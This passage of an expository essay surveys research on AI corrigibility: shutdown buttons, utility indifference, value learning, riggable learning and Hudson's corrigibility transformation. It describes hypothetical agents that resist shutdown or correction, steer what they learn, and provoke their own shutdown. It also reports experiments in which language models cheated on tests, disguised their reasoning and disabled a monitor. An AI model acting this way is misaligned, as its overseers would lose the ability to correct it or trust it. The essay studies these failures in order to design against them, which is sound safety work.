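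The game also assumes that AIs can signal cooperation only through their goals. Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without adopting new goals. However, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early methods depended on programs matching exactly, and that being able to simulate other agents can make new threats possible.

### Copying whatever works

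A more general reply is that no goal has to lose, because those who hold it can copy whatever their rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which AIs with unwanted goals control 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. If the humans are divided into 99 groups of equal size, and each group can do whatever the AIs do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence over the future as the AIs, and humanity should keep 99% of it. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, concerns "flexible" influence, which people can decide how to use later.

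This is compatible with what Miller and colleagues say, because an agent can copy a change of goals too. If a paperclip maximizer wins trust by giving 90% of its weight to its allies' concerns, an AI that cares about human welfare can do the same and keep 10% for human welfare. Copying keeps either agent from falling behind the other, but both still lose most of what they wanted.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which copying might fail. For example, agents with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't make the same threat. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than others. Humans also care about the present, so they might spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the long-term future. If AIs hold 1% of all resources and spend everything on that goal, their share of the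 spending is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on, and adds that a majority can often stop a minority from doing harm. In the comments, Wei Dai points out that people who keep their influence may still get a bad outcome, because they may make serious mistakes about how to use it.

Joe Carlsmith is more worried. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available agreement would, as in an arms race. Everyone then has a reason to agree, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. In the second, some values have a built-in advantage that others can't copy.

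His main example is "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep most of it for paperclips. A locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. If this lets it grow 1% more in each round of expansion, and the advantage compounds, a locust that started level with the paperclip maximizer will be twice its size after 70 rounds and 100 times its size after about 460. Offering the locust a truce is useless, since it wants to burn galaxies. It also never faces the choice that Miller's AIs face, because it already has the goals needed to win the competition.

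Carlsmith also mentions less exotic traits that may give an agent an advantage, such as being willing to lie or not stopping to reflect. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value also doesn't need to use resources to prevent its values from drifting. If preventing drift takes a lot of resources, goal preservation is itself a handicap, and the agents that survive may be those that cared least about keeping their values.

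Several people have challenged parts of this. A commenter on the talk thinks it about 80% likely that defence will be easier than attack in space, so that whoever reaches a galaxy first can usually hold it. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. A member of the audience pointed out that bad values may also put their holders at a disadvantage. Carlsmith granted that he makes his case easier by choosing the most dangerous rival from all possible ones. This is a considerable concession, because values that would win if someone held them may never be held by anyone. But in the talk he suggests there may be steady pressure towards such values, since agents may gain by coming to value power for its own sake.

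If the pressure is real, somebody would have to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too strong, perhaps by limiting reproduction, weapons or the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening because the power to enforce such limits could produce tyranny or stagnation. A civilization that restrained itself might also lose to aliens that did not, although he suspects there are none within reach.

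How bad it would be to lose depends on what the winners would be like. Carlsmith thinks they would probably have to be intelligent, and might be conscious. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. Perhaps competition rewards cooperation, and cooperation leads agents to value friendship. In a LessWrong discussion of the talk, a critic objected that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to cooperate without valuing cooperation for its own sake, much as Martin did with Joan. This is a good objection if the AIs can hide their motives. If they can read one another's goals, as Miller and colleagues suppose, pretending will often fail, and competition may favour AIs that really care about their allies. But competition would give them no such reason to care about anyone too weak to be a useful ally.

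## Designing agents that accept changes to their goals

An AI that changes its goals to win an ally does so to serve the goals it already has. Its designers may want a change that serves none of those goals. Suppose they build an AI to make paperclips and then realize they need staples. A future spent making staples is nearly worthless by the AI's present goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent the correction, as the 2016 theorems on goal preservation suggest. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six recent language models that could rewrite their own instructions kept a shared core of stated values, though the experiments did not show that their behaviour stayed the same.

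### What corrigibility requires

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues say that a corrigible agent should at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair any safety measure that breaks, or tell them that it has broken. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

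They study the simplest correction, a shutdown button, as a small model of the general problem. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
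5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers or interfere with the button. If such behavior is only penalized, an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

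### Compensating the agent

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 by its present goal if its programmers leave it alone, and 4 by its new goal if they change it. If it maximizes its score under whichever goal it ends up with, it gains 6 by preventing the change. If it instead expects to score 13 by the new goal, it gains 3 by bringing the change about, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

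Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong first proposed in 2010, removes both incentives. Let u be the present utility function and v the new one. After the change, the agent maximizes

v − E[v | change] + E[u | no change]

With the first set of numbers, this is v − 4 + 10, or v + 6. The agent expects 10 whether or not the change happens, so it has no preference between the two. If the new goal would score 13, the adjustment subtracts 3. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change which act scores highest on v, so the changed agent pursues its new goal normally. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

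But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the change possible. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes software for heavy building machinery. Making the machines obey shutdown commands would lower its score on its normal goal by 0.01 units, while omitting this feature would make a shutdown 1,000 units worse by the shutdown goal. The agent omits it, because its compensation for a shutdown would rise by the same 1,000 units. This violates the fourth condition. Armstrong acknowledges a similar drawback, that the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. The day before its designers switch its goal from paperclips to staples, it would melt down every stapling machine to make one more paperclip.

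A subtler failure comes from how the method calculates compensation. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the method calculates that the agent would score 10 if nobody pressed the button, and gives it that much in compensation after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. For the same reason, it would want to stop people from shutting it down after good news, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this, but they consider the machinery problem harder.

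Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a more general limit. If an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, no single reward function meets all five conditions in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, replace its rewards with higher ones, or earn rewards in states that humans consider catastrophic. Nayebi instead gives the agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Their weights differ enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

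### Making the designers' goal something to learn

Designers could instead give the agent a goal that they never need to replace. According to the LessWrong entry *value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should start with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a related design in which a human and a robot both earn rewards according to the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function at first and has to learn it from what the human does.

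If the human then asks for staples instead of paperclips, the robot revises a belief about the human's reward function, but its final value is still to serve that function. Like the farmer who didn't know whether the summer would be dry, the robot has a reason, by Good's theorem, to want the information.

An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good for a human can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot lets the human decide, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it only when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4.

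The result depends on what else the robot knows. As *The Veto Variable* explains, a robot that could get the same information elsewhere might disable the switch, find out the answer and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey has pointed out that a robot with mistaken beliefs about human rationality or values can also resist correction. If the robot in the example wrongly thought that humans decide no better than a coin toss, it would value waiting at 1 and act at once.

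Uncertainty also doesn't help when the mistake is in the rule for learning. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right target.

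### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal may prefer to learn some goals rather than others. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 unit under the corresponding utility function. If it doesn't ask its programmers which is right, it will kill three people, because this has an expected utility of ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever they say is right.

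| How the agent judges what it will do | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, mixed values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then, knowing that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent applies the current-values test and so prefers not to learn. Judging later acts by later values solves this problem only while the agent can't predict the programmers' answer. Once it knows they will say "cake", it avoids asking, because it would rather keep its mixed values, which are easier to satisfy.

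Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

This resembles the reflection principle that London and Mohseni use for value refinement. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must already be sure that cake is right, so it will bake one cake whether or not it asks. Armstrong finds that the rule must also hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent doesn't know which option is easier, and expects someone to tell it that the harder one is right. On average, this leaves cake and death equally likely. But the agent would avoid that person, because it would end up with 1 unit instead of 1.5. Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that follows the full rule.

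In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Becoming a banker scores 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor scores 1 if medicine is the goal. If the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, asking either parent reveals a fact that the child can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning process what Armstrong and colleagues call riggable.

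A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 unit, whether it is judged as a future banker or a future doctor. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 by its undecided goal and got −0.1 by the goal they would have given it.

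Preventing an agent from shifting the average over its possible goals isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins. With or without the arrangement, its goal is equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins". But the agent makes the arrangement because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

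Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on something the agent can't affect. An agent with the goal "whatever someone writes in this envelope in an hour" can write the note itself. If the goal is instead whatever that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing the note. The designers then have to define that hypothetical situation exactly and in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. This is a serious limitation, because designers want to correct an agent when something happens that they didn't foresee.

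### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* converts almost any goal into a version that accepts corrections. In its main example, an agent on a grid earns a reward for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may send the agent a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. By default, the agent takes the direct route and refuses any request. If it can't refuse, it detours to press the button. If it earns a large enough bonus for shutting down, it crosses the tile repeatedly until it gets a request.

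Hudson's method first allows the agent to refuse updates at no cost, so that it doesn't need to do anything else to prevent them. It then changes what the agent is trying to maximize. Let Q(a, refuse) be the total reward, by the original goal, that the agent predicts from taking action a, refusing updates and continuing to pursue that goal. The new rewards are

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

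where δ is any positive bonus. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 1 if it accepts them, the detour is worth 8 either way, and δ is 1.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting | 1 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refusing | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accepting | 8 | 9 |

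The agent now takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. It still takes the long term into account, because Q does. Nayebi's impossibility proof doesn't apply because this agent doesn't add up rewards over time. Soares and colleagues' coin problem doesn't seem to arise either. An agent that refused the shutdown would still be left with tails, so it would gain nothing from the arm.

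Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. A goal fails this test if the agent presses the button to protect it, because the agent would have no reason to do so if the goal were certain to survive. The transformed goal passes because its rewards depend only on what would happen if the agent refused updates. An agent that refuses updates keeps its goal anyway, so guaranteeing the goal's survival would not change the agent's best actions.

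The proof covers only basic goals. If the world also responds only to the agent's actions, the transformed agent achieves its original goal as well as the untransformed agent would until someone sends an update. Hudson proves that no other corrigible goal could do better.

A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent reason to create other agents only if their goals are recursively corrigible too. To achieve this, Hudson penalizes every action that creates an agent without such a goal, with a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. This deals with the machinery problem, but it assumes designers can list those actions. Hudson elsewhere argues against listing every way an agent might block updates, because the agent may find one its designers missed, and the same objection applies here.

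Hudson also tests whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to change that goal. The test takes each action that would change the goal and caps its value, judged by the present goal, at what the agent would get in the same situation with its goal intact. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change its goal. The chess player who could get 7 by coming to value sportsmanship and 6 otherwise fails this test, although the change passes the current-values test. The transformed goal gives no such incentive, even if training leaves the agent caring about the reward signal itself, because the agent receives its reward before any change takes effect.

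In the first experiment, Hudson trained agents 64 times with each method on a grid like the one in the example, where the tile sent a request 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, while agents with ordinary training accepted it in 6%. Adding a bonus for shutting down worth four times the reward for reaching the target raised the 6% rate only to 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 62.5% of runs and never shut down.

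In the second, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was scarce, transformed agents accepted an update in 95% of test environments, compared with 74% for agents with a large bonus and 5% for ordinarily trained agents. Where fruit was plentiful, the large bonus worked almost as well as the transformation.

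The third experiment gave three language models 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, and they were told that it would shut them down if it caught them cheating.

| Goal in the prompt | Cheated | Disguised their reasoning | Disabled the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without getting caught | 91.7% | 16.2% | Not possible |
| The same, with a command to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 17.3% | 73.4% |
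| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The monitor caught nearly all the cheating in every version. But the third prompt instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The drop from 73.4% to 1.0% therefore mainly shows that they followed this instruction. It provides little evidence about whether training could give a model such a goal, which Hudson leaves to later experiments.

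### Whether the agent endorses the change

An agent with utility indifference doesn't mind a change of goals. A value learner treats the change as information about what its designers want, and so passes Skyrms's test for learning. If it hears that it will be making staples next year, for example, it has a reason to think that its designers want staples. A transformed agent prefers to accept the change because it gets a bonus for doing so, but the bonus is the same whatever the new goal is, so the agent endorses accepting the change without endorsing the new goal.

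The philosopher Simon Goldstein has proposed an agent that could endorse the change itself, using Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future utilities. His paperclip maximizer has made 500 paperclips. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a score of 1,000. If it switches, it will make 500 staples, which its new goal values at 10 units each. With equal weights, switching is worth

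½ × 500 + ½ × 5,000 = 2,750

so the agent welcomes the change. But it would be just as glad to value each paperclip at 10, and it might manipulate its designers into making that change. One of Goldstein's remedies is to give generous new goals less weight. If the present goal has a weight of eight-ninths, switching is worth exactly 1,000 and the agent is indifferent again. Another is to count future goals only when judging actions that take little effort, so that designers can make the changes they want easy and all others hard.

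The designs also differ in how much an agent would give up to keep correction possible, for example by repairing a broken switch.

| Design | Attitude to the change | What the agent would give up to keep it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Doesn't mind it | Nothing |
| Value learning | Treats it as learning | Up to 4 units in the off-switch example |
| Corrigibility transformation | Prefers to accept, whatever the new goal | Nothing, since it gets the bonus even if no update arrives |
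| Goldstein's equal weights | Endorses it | Up to 1,750 units, and as much to bring it about |

Only the value learner has a reason to protect the switch but no reason to provoke its use. It loses its reason to protect the switch once it is sure what its designers want. If it were certain that its plan was worth 10, letting a fallible human decide could only lower the expected result.

### Who may change the goals

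An agent that accepts any change to its goals protects none of its values, including the ones its designers got right. A medical system that let anyone rewrite its goals would work as readily for a poisoner as for a doctor. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good and that a beneficial agent can resist correction. Nayebi's design guarantees a benefit only if the overseer always stops the agent when she expects it to do harm, and if shutting it down is not itself harmful.

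Whether an agent should accept changes to its goals depends on who is likely to make them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the original goals contain a mistake whose correction would prevent 50 units of damage, and that a hijacker would cause 100 units. Accepting changes is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hijacking is below 10%.

The usual reply is that an agent should accept changes only from those entitled to make them. Armstrong wants the agent to resist illegitimate attempts to change its values, and Hudson's definition covers only designated channels. In Hudson's first experiment, the agent was supposed to disable a second tile that sent unauthorized shutdown signals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It says that designing agents that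 defer to the right people and still refuse to be misused is an unsolved problem. This is difficult partly because the developer, the company that deploys the agent and its users may all have some claim to direct it, and someone has to decide whose claim comes first.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes giving an agent only one top-level goal, corrigibility towards a designated principal. The agent then has no other final value that could conflict with correction, but the outcome depends on that principal. Hudson warns that whoever controls the channel for updating the agent's goals could replace a broadly beneficial goal with one that serves private interests, and suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may send which updates. Even a legitimate overseer is a poor safeguard if the agent controls what she believes. *Human Control* (Carey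 and Everitt, 2023) therefore describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a capable agent might endorse corrigibility by its own reasoning, because keeping people's trust helps it work with them. But like the AIs that Miller and colleagues describe, such an agent would lose this reason once it was powerful enough not to need anyone's trust.

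An agent that valued corrigibility for its own sake would be more reliable, but its designers would have to decide whether it should let them remove that value too. Hudson's definition allows authorized updates to any goal at any time, so a corrigible agent would accept an update that made it refuse all later ones. Designers could rule out that one change, but the agent would then resist their attempts to change one of its values, so they would have to get that value right the first time.
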